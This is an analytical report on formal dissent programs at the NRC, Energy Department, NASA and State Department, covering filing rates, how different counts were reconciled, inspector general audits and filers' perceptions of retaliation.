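# Formal dissent programs in safety-critical agencies: how often staff use them and how far they trust them

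## What are formal dissent programs, and what can be measured about them?

A formal dissent program is a written procedure that lets staff record their disagreement with a decision or position and requires their organization to answer. Several United States agencies have such programs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has two. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons work and cleaning up old nuclear sites, has one, as do NASA and the State Department. People who submit a formal dissent are called filers.

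Agencies have often created these programs after something went badly wrong, according to *Stifling Dissent* (2020), Van Schooten and Schwellenbach's review of six agencies for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan watchdog group. NASA set up its procedure after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the State Department's grew out of the Vietnam War. The programs are meant to let a specialist who has spotted a flaw reach someone senior enough to act, even when the managers in between disagree.

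### Dissent, everyday argument and whistleblowing

Most disagreement at work never becomes a formal dissent, and the agencies intend this. NRC staff must normally discuss the disagreement with a supervisor or the responsible managers before filing, and must name them on the form. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, give examples of remarks that fall short of formal dissent, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a team member faced with a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file. Filing adds a written record and a decision by someone higher up, but NRC staff must still carry out tasks that follow from a position they have formally disputed.

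Whistleblowing differs from dissent. An internal NRC Office of Enforcement study of reprisal, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), defines whistleblowing as the lawful disclosure of information that an employee reasonably believes shows a broken law or rule, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A dissenter need not think that anyone has done wrong. An engineer may find a safety margin too thin, or a diplomat may think a visa policy foolish. The nuclear agencies therefore send allegations of fraud, waste and abuse outside their dissent programs, chiefly to the inspector general, an office inside each agency that audits and investigates it independently of its management.

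The line between a professional disagreement and a warning of danger is less clear than the forms suggest, because an unsafe decision can be both a bad judgment and a danger to the public. The distinction matters most for legal protection. According to the NRC study, raising a differing view is protected activity under nuclear safety law if the employee can reasonably connect it to some harm. Protection is less certain elsewhere. POGO gives the example of an Energy Department employee who objects to closing a program for detecting nuclear explosions. The law might treat the objection as a warning of danger or as a debatable disagreement about policy. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower retaliation claims from government employees, told POGO that nobody had yet tested whether the whistleblower statute covers the use of a dissent channel. An employee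 who follows the official dissent procedure may therefore have weaker protection than a colleague who reports a crime.

### How the five procedures work

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign off on the draft, a step called concurrence. An employee who objects can instead file a non-concurrence, a procedure that POGO dates to 2006. Under the governing directive, NRC (2020), the document's author, anyone on the sign-off list, and staff assigned to contribute to or review the draft may use the procedure. Other employees may ask management for permission to use it, but contractors may not. The employee explains the objection on a form, the supervisor can add comments, and a coordinator manages the review. A senior executive above the official who signs the document then approves the outcome. The procedure has no fixed time limit because its pace depends on the document's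 due date. An employee can also ask to be taken off the sign-off list, which leaves no non-concurrence on record, so a count of non-concurrences misses some of the people who refused to sign.

The commission's differing professional opinion (DPO) program handles disagreements with positions the agency has already established, which non-concurrence does not cover. Sources disagree on when it began. NRC's *Internal Safety Culture Task Force Final Report Appendices* dates it to about 1976, apparently in response to staff who were airing technical concerns in public, while POGO gives 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The dates may refer to different versions. Under the directive in NRC (2023), both employees and contractors may file. A program manager screens the submission and may first try "rapid resolution", usually a meeting between the filer and the official who will decide.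 If they agree and the filer withdraws, the case closes. Otherwise, a panel of experts with no stake in the issue reviews it, and the filer may suggest members. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies then decides. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports to them. The agency aims to decide cases within 135 business days and appeals within 77. Filers who want confidentiality can work through a surrogate, but the program does not take anonymous submissions. In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, urged the commission to make the program faster and add ways of settling cases without escalation.

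The Energy Department borrowed the name and part of the design from the NRC. It approved its first policy, *Differing Professional Opinions on Technical Issues Related to Environment, Safety, and Health* (2006), after reviewing the Columbia disaster and a 2002 near miss at a commercial nuclear plant. The order that replaced it, *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011), is narrower than the NRC's directive. The opinion must concern a technical issue and differ from a management decision or established practice, and the employee must believe it has not been adequately considered. There must also be a reasonable probability of significant harm to the environment, safety or health if nobody acts. Federal, contractor and subcontractor employees may all file. An expert panel reviews the case, and a "final decision manager" decides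 it. Where practicable, this person is above or independent of the manager who made the contested decision. An under secretary rules on appeals. The department accepts neither anonymous nor confidential filings and, according to its web page, reserves the procedure for "rare cases".

NASA's Formal Dissent procedure was called the dissenting opinion until 2020. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explained to NASA engineers in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* that anyone, regardless of seniority, may use it to contest a decision they think is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review. The filer goes to the "technical authority", a chain of engineering, safety and medical officials that runs parallel to project management. The two sides write down the details they agree on, then their separate views of the risks. If the filer is not satisfied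 with the decision, the case can go up level by level to the NASA Administrator. According to POGO, managers usually hold off on the contested decision in the meantime, but they may go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk. Staff can also report safety hazards anonymously through a separate, older system that dates from 1987.

The State Department's Dissent Channel carries disagreement about foreign policy to the Secretary of State and other senior leaders. POGO dates it to 1971, but *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by department historian Berndt and former channel overseer Holzer, reports that the department recognized a right to dissent in February 1971 and officially created the channel in April 1972. Early messages also covered waste and fraud, until an inspector general's office and whistleblower laws took over that work. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department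 of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) described it as open to any U.S. citizen employee of the department or of the U.S. Agency for International Development. The Secretary's Policy Planning Staff handles the messages and has two working days to acknowledge each one and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. These arrangements may be changing, because the department's manual (State Department, 2025) has marked its sections on the Policy Planning Staff, and on the Open Forum that clears the replies, as "under review" since April 2025.

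### Channels that report and channels that resolve

POGO sorts these programs by what they require of agency leaders. A reporting channel is meant to make leaders aware of a view that layers of management might otherwise filter out, and it gives them few duties to investigate. The Dissent Channel is the best-known example. A resolution channel must arrive at the agency's position on the disputed question. The DPO programs and NASA's procedure work this way, mostly because their disputes are technical and an expert panel or a senior engineer may be able to settle them. Resolution takes longer and requires more work from everyone involved, but it is much more likely to produce a change that an outsider can identify. It also makes anonymity difficult, since the reviewers need to question the filer.

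Non-concurrence does not fit the scheme neatly. POGO groups it with the resolution channels, but the NRC's directive describes it as a "communication tool" that keeps management informed while a decision is still open.

This distinction affects how each program's success should be measured. The share of DPOs that led to some change in practice is a reasonable, if rough, measure of a program that exists to settle disputes. It would be an unfair measure of the Dissent Channel, which has done its job once senior officials have read and considered the message. But that standard is so easy to meet that it can hardly distinguish a good channel from a useless one. A better test would be whether the replies engage with the argument, though outsiders can seldom apply it because the department keeps messages and replies confidential.

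### Retaliation, reprisal and the chilling effect

Much of the evidence about dissent programs concerns the harm that filers suffer or fear, and the terms for it differ in meaning. The 2018 NRC study uses "reprisal" broadly, to cover harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination by managers or fellow employees against someone who has raised a concern or differing view related to the agency's mission. Retaliation is the part of reprisal that only an employer can commit. It is an adverse personnel action, including the withholding of a benefit, that someone takes, recommends or threatens because of the dissent. A lower appraisal, a missed bonus or a transfer to a lesser job would qualify if the dissent were the reason. Whistleblower law forbids retaliation, but colleagues who shun a filer may commit reprisal without breaking the law.

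A chilling effect occurs when an event, a decision or a failure to act leads people to believe that management suppresses or discourages concerns, or that raising one will bring reprisal. A chilled work environment is a chilling effect that reaches several people, work groups or levels of staff. The Office of Enforcement wrote these definitions for its study, not as agency policy, though many match the commission's directives.

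A workplace can therefore be chilled even when no reprisal has taken place. Suppose, to adapt one of the study's examples, that an employee files a non-concurrence and then receives a lower rating for unrelated reasons. The employee concludes that the rating was punishment and tells the office, and the next person with an objection keeps quiet. For this reason the study treats perception as being as important as reality, which seems right for predicting how staff will behave. But perception doesn't help determine whether managers have punished anyone. The NRC's test for an initial showing of discrimination has four parts: the employee raised a concern, an adverse action followed, the people responsible knew about the concern, and the concern was at least part of the reason for the action. Filers can usually speak to the first two from their own experience, but the fourth depends on somebody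 else's motives.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The simplest thing to measure about a program is how much staff use it, usually by the filing rate, which is the number of formal dissents per 1,000 eligible staff per year. The rate depends on who counts as eligible. POGO put the Energy Department's own workforce at 14,000 and its contractors' at over 95,000, all of whom may file. A hypothetical ten filings a year would be a rate of about 0.7 if only the department's own staff are counted, and about 0.09 if contractors are included.

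Willingness to use a program is whether staff predict they would use it if they had a serious disagreement, and they risk nothing by predicting it. Trust in a fair hearing is the belief that the panel or official would weigh the objection on its merits. The last quantity is what happens afterwards to filers' ratings, assignments and promotions, and how colleagues treat them.

How often staff use a dissent program may not reflect how far they trust it. One engineer may have complete faith in the review panel and still not file, for fear of what the branch chief will write in the next appraisal. Another may expect to lose and file anyway, so that the objection is on record if the equipment fails. Low use can also have several causes. Some employees interviewed by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) attributed it to fear and a sense that filing was futile, while some former senior officials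 thought staff might be comfortable dissenting in less formal ways.

### The instruments

Six kinds of evidence bear on these quantities, and each leaves something out.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general audit | Case files, ratings and interviews, gathered independently of management | A manager's motive, if nobody wrote it down |
| Agency self-assessment | Full case records, processing times and filers' comments | Faults that the office running the program has reason to overlook |
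| Safety culture survey (a questionnaire to all staff on whether safety comes first and whether they can raise concerns) | Willingness, fear and trust across the workforce, and trends over the years | What really happened to any filer |
| Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), the government-wide staff survey | How agencies compare on the same question | Opinion of a particular dissent program, unless the agency adds a question |
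| Filer survey (a questionnaire only to people who have used a program) | First-hand experience of the process and its aftermath | Why others stayed silent, or whether a perceived penalty was a real one |
| Exit survey | Whether fear of reprisal helped to drive someone out | The views of those who stay |

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of instrument. The FEVS asks whether employees can disclose a suspected violation of law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal. This question is about whistleblowing, so someone could answer yes and still fear the consequences of filing a DPO. From 2015 to 2017, the NRC added its own questions about differing views to the survey, which are closer to the subject but cover only that agency. In a 2015 safety culture survey, the NRC's inspector general asked staff directly whether they were willing to use the two programs, then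 asked those who were unwilling, but not those who were unsure, for their reasons.

Surveys of filers are the most direct measure of what filing is like, but they are also the weakest statistically. The NRC surveyed people whose cases had closed by the end of 2013, and later those whose cases closed from 2014 through 2016. The pools were so small that the commission redacted the response figures when it released the 2018 study, so that readers couldn't identify respondents. According to the study, these surveys should not be used to draw general conclusions about the agency's climate, but their size is no excuse to dismiss what filers reported. Filers with a grievance may be more eager to answer than others, or more afraid to, and with so few people either tendency could change the percentages a lot.

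Some figures are unavailable because nobody has collected them. NASA settles dissents at the lowest level it can, and POGO found that it keeps no central file of them. The State Department's inspector general is responsible for investigating retaliation against users of the Dissent Channel but does not specifically track which retaliation complaints arose from use of the channel.

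## How often do staff file formal dissents?

Staff rarely file formal dissents in the two agencies with usable totals. NRC staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year. State Department staff sent almost nine Dissent Channel messages a year between 1972 and 2017. Both rates are below one per 1,000 eligible staff per year. NRC staff seem to use the non-concurrence procedure more, though the commission has published less about it. The Energy Department and NASA appear to publish no totals.

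### Counts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In November 2014 the NRC reported that staff had filed 28 DPOs since 2004. Officials had decided 24 of them and one filer had withdrawn, which leaves three still open. The commission relaunched the program in May 2004, so the total covers about ten and a half years. If we take the commission's workforce as about 3,755 people, the filing rate is:

- 28 DPOs ÷ 10.5 years ≈ 2.7 DPOs a year
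- 2.7 DPOs a year ÷ 3.755 thousand staff ≈ 0.7 per 1,000 staff per year

At that rate, an office of 1,000 people would see a DPO about every 17 months. If every DPO came from a different person, about 2% of staff would file one in a 30-year career. The exact headcount matters little, since a workforce of 4,000 also gives about 0.7 DPOs per 1,000 people a year. Contractors matter more, because they may also file DPOs under the NRC's 2023 directive. Counting them would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

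DPOs were more frequent at first than the average suggests. An NRC news release (2006) reported that the commission accepted nine between May 2004 and the end of 2005, which is 5.4 a year, or about 1.4 per 1,000 staff. The other 19 came over nearly nine years, at about 2.1 a year, or 0.6 per 1,000. If the underlying rate had been constant, nine or more of the 28 would fall in those first 20 months by chance only about one time in forty, so the early burst was probably real. Perhaps the relaunch drew out disputes that staff had been holding back, though the published figures cannot confirm this.

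According to the same release, the commission accepted nine DPOs and returned two other submissions as premature because staff were still reviewing the issues. The total is therefore nine or eleven, depending on whether returned submissions count as filings. It is unclear whether the later total of 28 includes returned submissions.

Staff file so few DPOs that changes from year to year mean little. If they filed at a steady average of 2.7 a year, with each filing independent of the others (a Poisson process), about one year in 14 would have no DPOs and about one in 19 would have six or more, even if staff felt the same about the program throughout. A rise from two filings to five is therefore almost no evidence that staff attitudes have changed, unless it lasts.

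### Non-concurrences and the newest figures

The best public record of non-concurrences is a bar chart of each year from 2007 to 2019 on a 2020 NRC conference poster, *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*. The chart's scale runs to 25, so staff presumably filed no more than 25 in any of those years, or 6.7 per 1,000 staff. Charting software usually sets the top of the scale just above the tallest bar, so the busiest year probably saw about 20 or more. The scale on the poster's DPO chart runs to 10, which roughly suggests that staff filed two or three times as many non-concurrences as DPOs in each procedure's busiest year.

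The total workforce is a poor denominator for non-concurrences, because many employees may have no draft document to review in a given year. The rate among people who had the opportunity to object must be higher than the rate among all staff. Dividing by the number of documents might make more sense. The commission has said it makes "hundreds if not thousands of decisions each year". Twenty-five non-concurrences would involve at most 2.5% of decisions if it made 1,000, and at most 0.5% if it made 5,000.

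The 2019 bar on the poster seems to be the newest yearly figure available to the public. The Office of Enforcement runs both programs, but the contents list of NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 has no section on either. The report deals with the office's main job, penalizing companies that break nuclear safety rules. In September 2026, a letter to the NRC's chairman about the commission's rewriting of its regulations under a presidential order, which involves 27 rulemakings, asked for the non-concurrences that staff had filed (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). An answer could give outsiders their first look in years at how often staff object, during a period when they might have more reason than usual to do so.

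Any newer figures would be hard to compare with the old ones, because the NRC has since tried to settle more disputes before anyone files. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the Office of Enforcement step in when it learned that a filing was imminent and look for a less demanding way to resolve the disagreement, such as a meeting or a mediator. It also recommended sending some issues to other agency programs. By April 2019 the NRC was telling staff that it had recently changed both procedures to make them more efficient and effective (NRC, 2019). Successful early settlement should reduce filings even if staff disagree with management as often as before.

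### Why there is no reliable total before 2004

The DPO program was more than 20 years old by 2004, but nobody can calculate a reliable filing rate for its first decades. When auditors tried to establish the basic numbers for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), they concluded that the agency had no accurate list of its DPOs.

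At that time, the dissent process had two stages. An employee first filed a differing professional view (DPV), which a panel in the employee's own office or region reviewed. An employee who was dissatisfied with the outcome could then file a DPO with the Executive Director for Operations or the commissioners. Regional administrators and office directors kept the DPV files, the human resources office monitored the number of DPOs, and the Chief Information Officer stored the completed ones.

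The auditors asked for DPO files from 1995 onwards. Human resources gave them a list of closed cases and a memo saying that staff had done "extensive research" to compile it. The list covered only 1987 to 1998. It left out DPOs that had closed without completing the process, and it included one that was still open and one filed anonymously, which the rules did not allow. Some of the files were on microfiche. When the auditors asked for particular files, staff sent them back to the Executive Director's office, which had not consistently sent its resolved cases to the archive.

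DPV records were no better. The auditors examined four regional and three headquarters offices, and only three of the seven recorded how many DPVs they had received. One headquarters office could not account for any DPV files from before 1998. Staff said that in at least two cases, nobody set up a panel to hear the issue.

Most of these faults would make a total too low, since cases missing from the files cannot be counted. But adding the two stages together would make it too high, because every DPO was supposed to have been a DPV first. To get a figure for the 1990s, a researcher would need to decide whether to count a dispute that went through both stages once or twice, and then find files that may no longer exist.

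The auditors recommended that the Executive Director track every DPV and DPO in the agency. Management agreed in part, and replied that it had already strengthened tracking in December 1999. The 2004 relaunch put the DPO program in the Office of Enforcement under a single manager. This is a good reason to trust the total of 28 more than any earlier count, and not to read the difference between the two periods as a trend.

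### Reconciling the Dissent Channel totals

Published counts of Dissent Channel messages differ widely, but most of them agree fairly well once we work out which years each one covers.

The most misleading figure is 123 messages, which is often given as the total for 1971 to 2011. It almost certainly covers only the first 13 years or so. The journalist Kai Bird reported 123 dissents since the channel began in 1971 in his article *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, dated November 12, 1984. Diplomats kept sending messages after that, so the total can't have been the same in 2011. The Congressional Research Service also cited internal sources that counted more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995. Somebody seems to have copied Bird's total and attached a later end date to it. The mistaken version implies that staff sent about three messages a year, roughly a third of the real average.

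The most complete count comes from Berndt and Holzer (2023), who found 404 dissent messages in the State Department's retired files. Their article in The Foreign Service Journal also gives an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The 404 messages are probably the ones behind that average, since 404 over those 46 calendar years is about 8.8 a year. POGO's range of five to ten a year over the channel's first half-century is consistent with this but less precise, and implies a total of roughly 250 to 500.

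| Count | Period it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 messages | 1971 and 1972 | Berndt and Holzer |
| 123 messages | 1971 to November 1984, often misdated to 2011 | Bird |
| More than 200 messages | 1971 to 1995 | Internal sources cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| 404 messages, almost nine a year | Probably 1972 to 2017 | Retired State Department files |
| Five to ten a year | About 1971 to 2020 | POGO |
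| 28 or 33 messages | 1977, the busiest year | Bird gives 28, the retired files give 33 |

The two counts for 1977 are harder to reconcile. The better number is probably 33, because Berndt and Holzer used the department's own files, while Bird wrote seven years after the event and drew on dozens of interviews. Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Melbourne, may explain the gap. According to Bird, he sent as many as a dozen dissent messages that year. Some were ordinary reports on Australian labor unrest that he sent through the dissent channel because the embassy would not forward them. The ambassador argued that this was an improper use of the channel. Someone compiling a total in the early 1980s might have left out a few of these messages, though there is no direct evidence of this.

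The counts for the first two years also differ. Berndt and Holzer count five messages in 1971 and 1972 together, while Bird counts none in 1971 and four in 1972. The extra message might be the Blood telegram of 1971, in which Consul General Archer Blood and 20 members of his staff protested American policy during the mass killings in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a Dissent Channel message, even though it was sent before the channel officially existed.

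Use has varied a lot within these totals. Bird reported only five messages in 1983 and three in the first ten months of 1984, down from around 30 in 1977. Use must have recovered afterwards if the counts in the table are roughly comparable, because they imply that staff sent at least seven messages a year between 1985 and 1995, and up to nine a year from 1996 to 2017. The subjects also changed with events. Berndt and Holzer found that a quarter of messages in the channel's first 20 years were from or about the Western Hemisphere, when the United States was deeply involved in Central America. In the 1990s, the decade of the Balkan wars and NATO expansion, more than a third were about Europe.

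Outsiders cannot check most of this. The retired files are still classified. In 2018, however, the department released many of the older messages, all at least 35 years old, in response to a freedom of information request. Since 2017, the public has learned of particular messages, such as the July 2021 warning from diplomats in Kabul that the Afghan government might collapse, but not how many there have been.

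### Messages and signatures

In January 2017, nearly 1,000 State Department employees signed one Dissent Channel message against President Trump's first travel ban, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Staff had circulated the draft electronically to collect signatures. The message counts as one in the files, regardless of how many people signed it. If 1,000 employees had each sent their own, that would have been about two and a half times as many messages as the channel received from 1972 to 2017.

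The number of messages is a rough measure of how many separate disputes staff bring to the department's leaders. Each message needs an author with an argument, and the Policy Planning Staff has to write one substantive reply to it, even if a thousand people sign. The number of signatures is better evidence of how many people were willing to put their names to an objection. But signatures are not independent decisions, because people recruit their colleagues, and someone who signs after 800 others takes much less risk than the first signer. Signing also takes a few minutes, while writing a good dissent can take days.

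One person can also inflate a year's count. If Purcell did send a dozen messages in 1977, one person sent more than a third of the messages in the busiest year on record. The other 21 or so would still be well above average, so dissent probably did rise that year, but by less than the total increased.

The rate depends heavily on whether you count messages or signers. The Congressional Research Service put the department's 2017 workforce at 25,000, with 13,800 in the Foreign Service and 11,200 in the Civil Service. The travel ban message adds 0.04 messages per 1,000 staff to that year's rate, while its signers come to about 40 per 1,000.

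Ideally, agencies would publish both the number of dissents and the number of people who filed them. The NRC's total of 28 counts DPOs, so it also doesn't show how many people filed them, though nothing suggests that one person filed a large share.

### Comparing the rates

The Dissent Channel's long-run average of 8.8 messages a year is roughly 0.35 per 1,000 staff, based on the same 25,000 people, or half the NRC's rate for DPOs.

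| Program and period | Filings a year | Staff in the denominator | Filings per 1,000 staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC DPOs, 2004 to late 2014 | 2.7 | 3,755 | 0.7 |
| NRC non-concurrences, busiest year from 2007 to 2019 | Probably 20 to 25 | 3,755 | Probably 5 to 7 |
| Dissent Channel, 1972 to 2017 | 8.8 | 25,000 | 0.35 |
| Energy Department DPOs | No published total | 109,000 with contractors | Unknown |
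| NASA formal dissents | No central file | Unknown | Unknown |

The State Department figure is the least reliable of the three, because it divides a 46-year average by the headcount in a single year. If the eligible workforce averaged 15,000 over that period, the rate would be about 0.6 per 1,000. The 25,000 also leaves out American staff at the U.S. Agency for International Development, who could use the channel, and counting them would lower the rate. The 50,400 locally employed staff at overseas posts are excluded because the channel was open only to U.S. citizens.

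Even with a perfect headcount, the rates would not show that nuclear regulators are twice as ready to dissent as diplomats, because the programs cover different disputes. Diplomats have one formal channel for policy disagreements at any stage. NRC employees have two, and the DPO rate counts only disputes about settled positions. Adding non-concurrences, the NRC's other channel, would make the gap between the agencies several times wider. But a non-concurrence is filed during routine document sign-off, so it is a smaller step than writing to the Secretary of State. The rates are more useful for tracking one program over time, provided that its rules stay the same.

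### Agencies that do not count

No yearly total of Energy Department DPOs seems to be public. If the department's federal and contractor employees filed at the NRC's rate, it would receive about 77 DPOs a year, about ten of them from its own staff. The real number is probably much lower, because the department's procedure is narrower than the NRC's. Outsiders could test this guess if the department published one year's figure, split between its own staff and contractors.

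Dissents at NASA are hard to count because the agency settles them at the lowest level it can. A tally kept by senior officials would miss the disputes settled below them, which may well be the majority. Without a central file, getting a full total would require collecting the records of every project.

In March 2013, LinkVisum Consulting Group gave the NRC a benchmarking report on how other organizations measured their dissent programs. It covered NASA, the air traffic branch of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the drug evaluation center of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer. According to Harrison's later summary, NASA, the FAA and the FDA had no performance measure for their programs beyond questions in staff surveys. None of the three, then, was using case records to judge whether its program worked, though they may still have counted cases. The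 FDA ran its differing opinions through a single ombudsman, who would have been well placed to count them.

The benchmarking also found that the FAA's air traffic branch allowed staff to non-concur only with management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC accepts objections to a much wider range of documents, so the FAA would probably record fewer non-concurrences even if its staff were just as ready to object.

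By 2018 the NRC seems to have had better case records than the other agencies, but its records still left out a lot. Harrison's team collected more than 400 concerns about the two programs from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews, then checked them against the tracking systems. The systems held relevant data only on the complaints about slowness, and that data confirmed them. Managers also worried about how much work the cases took, but the commission had no figures on the hours staff spent on each one. Harrison recommended that the commission start recording those hours and track which dissents had made a positive difference.

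## What happened to nuclear regulatory staff who filed?

Many people who filed formal dissents at the NRC believed that their careers suffered for it. Inspector general audits in 2000 and 2010 recorded such complaints, as did later agency surveys of filers. There is much weaker evidence that managers actually punished anyone. Auditors confirmed that three people received lower ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but could not tie the ratings to the filings. By contrast, all nine DPO filers who replied to a later survey said that management had heard their views.

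### The 2000 audit

Between February and May 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 59 participants in the DPO program, including panel members, senior officials and 27 filers. The filers had submitted DPOs or differing professional views (DPVs), which were then the first stage of the process.

| What the auditors asked about | Answers from the 27 filers |
|---|---|
| Whether the agency directly addressed their issue | 9 said it did |
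| Whether the program was effective | 11 said no, 6 had no opinion |
| Whether the process was timely | 12 said yes, 8 said no, 7 had no opinion |
| Whether anyone notified them of delays | 5 said yes |
| Whether some form of retaliation follows filing | 16 said yes |
| Whether they would use the program again | 18 said yes, 3 said never |

The number of filers who would use the program again was twice the number who thought it had directly addressed their issue. They said, for example, that the issue was important or that they wanted to be sure it was fully considered. People who feel that strongly may keep filing even if they don't think the program works.

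The 16 who said that retaliation follows filing make up 59% of the group. That is not necessarily the share of filers whom managers punished, because the auditors asked whether retaliation occurs after filing, and someone who had only heard stories could say yes. One long-serving filer said he did not fear retaliation himself, yet he had recently advised a newer employee not to file because it would harm the newcomer's career.

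The 27 were probably not typical employees either. Filers told the auditors that people close to retirement are more willing to take the risk. If so, interviews with filers tend to understate the harm filing would do to someone in mid-career, because the people with the most to lose are missing. The agency had no accurate list of its DPOs, so nobody could check whether these 27 resembled other filers.

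### Thirty instances of perceived retaliation

Eighteen of the 59 people described 30 instances, all from personal experience, of what the auditors called perceived retaliation or chilling effect. The auditors listed them under 15 headings, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | What staff reported | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the filer's work or career | Damage to an appraisal or career (4), an investigation or allegation of wrongdoing against the person who raised the issue (3), removal from an area of expertise (2), loss of job opportunities in a hostile workplace (2), loss of training (1), having to report to the subject of the DPV (1) | 13 |
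| Poor handling of the dissent | A panel that skipped issues or managers who did not carry out its recommendations (6), no panel at all (2), a late decision (2), a panel that was not independent (1) | 11 |
| Lack of support, and other complaints | No help from management after filing (2), unreceptive lower managers (1), no time to write the DPV (1), managers turning a concern into a DPV without the employee writing one (1), release of the filer's name (1) | 6 |

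Only the 13 instances in the top row look much like retaliation in the strict sense of an adverse personnel action. A late decision is bad administration, but the auditors had reason to record it because the filer may well see it as punishment, and colleagues who hear about it may decide not to file. Still, "30 instances of retaliation" would be a misleading summary, and the auditors did not determine whether any of the 30 was retaliation.

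The most serious account came from a former employee, who said that while his DPO was open, his supervisor told him not to be surprised by his performance evaluation. He took this as a threat. He said the workplace became hostile, that he sensed hostility even from a few commissioners, and that he would still have been at the agency if he had not filed. He also doubted his panel's independence, because one member had to check calculations that the same member had originally worked on. The auditors left the matter for management to resolve.

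One filer received an award on a commissioner's recommendation, but his manager presented it "behind closed doors", and he concluded that the manager did not support him.

In at least one dispute, the choice of panel may have changed the outcome. Everyone on the DPV panel reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and the panel rejected the filer's opinion. The later DPO panel had no members from that director's staff, and it reversed the decision. The later panel may have had better information or more time, but a filer in that position could reasonably blame the reporting line for the first rejection.

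### Slow decisions and management's reply

The agency's guideline allowed 49 days for a decision on a DPV. Over the previous five years, the average decision time ranged from 45 to 198 days across offices, and only one of the seven offices the auditors examined met the suggested milestones. At headquarters, panels delivered 11% of their reports within the 30 days allowed.

DPOs took about 200 days on average, but that figure leaves out two very slow cases. One had been open for six years and another had taken five. The auditors calculated that adding the six-year case would raise the average to almost 700 days, and that adding both would raise it to more than 900. These figures fit together only if the 200-day average covered about three cases:

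- (3 × 200 + 6 × 365) ÷ 4 ≈ 700 days
- (3 × 200 + 6 × 365 + 5 × 365) ÷ 5 ≈ 920 days

About two in five differing professional opinions (DPOs) took at least five years. In the case that took five years, the panel reported its findings in 1991 and the filer waited until 1994 for a decision. The filer was apparently the former employee who faced a hostile workplace, and who said that in 2000 the agency had still not settled how to carry out the decision.

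In September 2000, the Executive Director for Operations, William Travers, replied to a draft of the audit. He objected to the word "resolve" because he thought it could lead filers to expect that their view would win. He wrote that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and that its success should depend on whether disclosure was accurate, complete and timely, not on whether filers or managers liked the outcome. He added that a 1994 review had found signs that employees who had used the process were more satisfied than those who had not.

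He was right that a program should not be judged by how satisfied the losing filers are. Even a good program will reject most dissents, because the agency has usually already considered the question. But the program did badly on the tests Travers proposed too. Six of the 30 complaints were that panels had skipped issues or that managers had not carried out the panels' recommendations, and most offices were late.

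Travers agreed, at least in part, with all seven recommendations, but wanted to delay some changes until the agency had seen the effect of its December 1999 revisions. On retaliation, the auditors recommended educating staff and managers so that "actions are not perceived as retaliatory", which addresses what filers believe. Nobody recommended checking whether filers' ratings had in fact dropped.

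### Lower ratings after non-concurrence

For its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), the NRC's Office of the Inspector General interviewed everyone it could identify and reach who had filed a non-concurrence or dealt with one. The 43 interviewees were 17 filers, 14 "document sponsors" (the team leaders or managers responsible for the drafts) and 12 officials who signed the documents. Eleven of the 17 filers were at grade GG-15, the top of the ordinary pay scale, or above it.

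Some filers said their performance evaluations had dropped because they filed. The auditors reviewed all available appraisals of known filers for the periods just before and after the filing. In three instances the filer's score fell, but nothing in the appraisals connected the lower scores with the non-concurrence.

These three cases are hard to interpret because the auditors did not report how many filers' scores rose, or how often scores fell among staff who had not filed. If the auditors had appraisals for 17 filers, and one NRC employee in six gets a lower score in an ordinary year, we would expect about three drops by chance. If only one in 50 does, the chance of three or more drops is about one in 200, and the result would be alarming. A table of ratings across the agency would have shown which rate was closer to the truth.

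The lack of any link in the appraisals does little to clear the managers, since a manager who marked someone down for dissenting would be unlikely to write that in the appraisal. But there may be an innocent explanation, since an employee already at odds with a supervisor may be more likely both to object to a draft and to get a worse rating. The auditors reasonably concluded that the three cases supported some employees' belief that the process carries a stigma.

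They also found that 30 of the 43 people did not understand their own rights, roles or responsibilities in the process. Some filers did not know they could ask to come off the sign-off list. Some document sponsors filled in the objection form for the filer, or decided whether the form should be public without consulting the filer, although the agency was supposed to do so. Twenty-two people misunderstood the purpose of the process. Some filers thought it had worked if management had considered their view, while some signing officials thought it had worked if somebody had raised a view at all. Travers and his auditors had much the same disagreement in 2000.

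In fiscal year 2010, NRC's two dissent programs shared the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, and the entire differing views budget was $3,000. The rules for non-concurrence had been "interim" since November 2006, and the auditors asked the agency to make them final by the end of 2011. NRC approved the final directive on March 14, 2014. NRC's *Status of Recommendations* (2014), a follow-up on the audit, came out that October, four years after the audit report.

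### The 2014 assessments

The NRC's Office of Enforcement published assessments of both programs in 2014. In a blog post that June, NRC (2014) called the non-concurrence results encouraging. Employees saw the process as a way to be heard, understood and answered, but some users felt they had faced negative consequences or that final decisions did not reflect their views. The post contained no figures.

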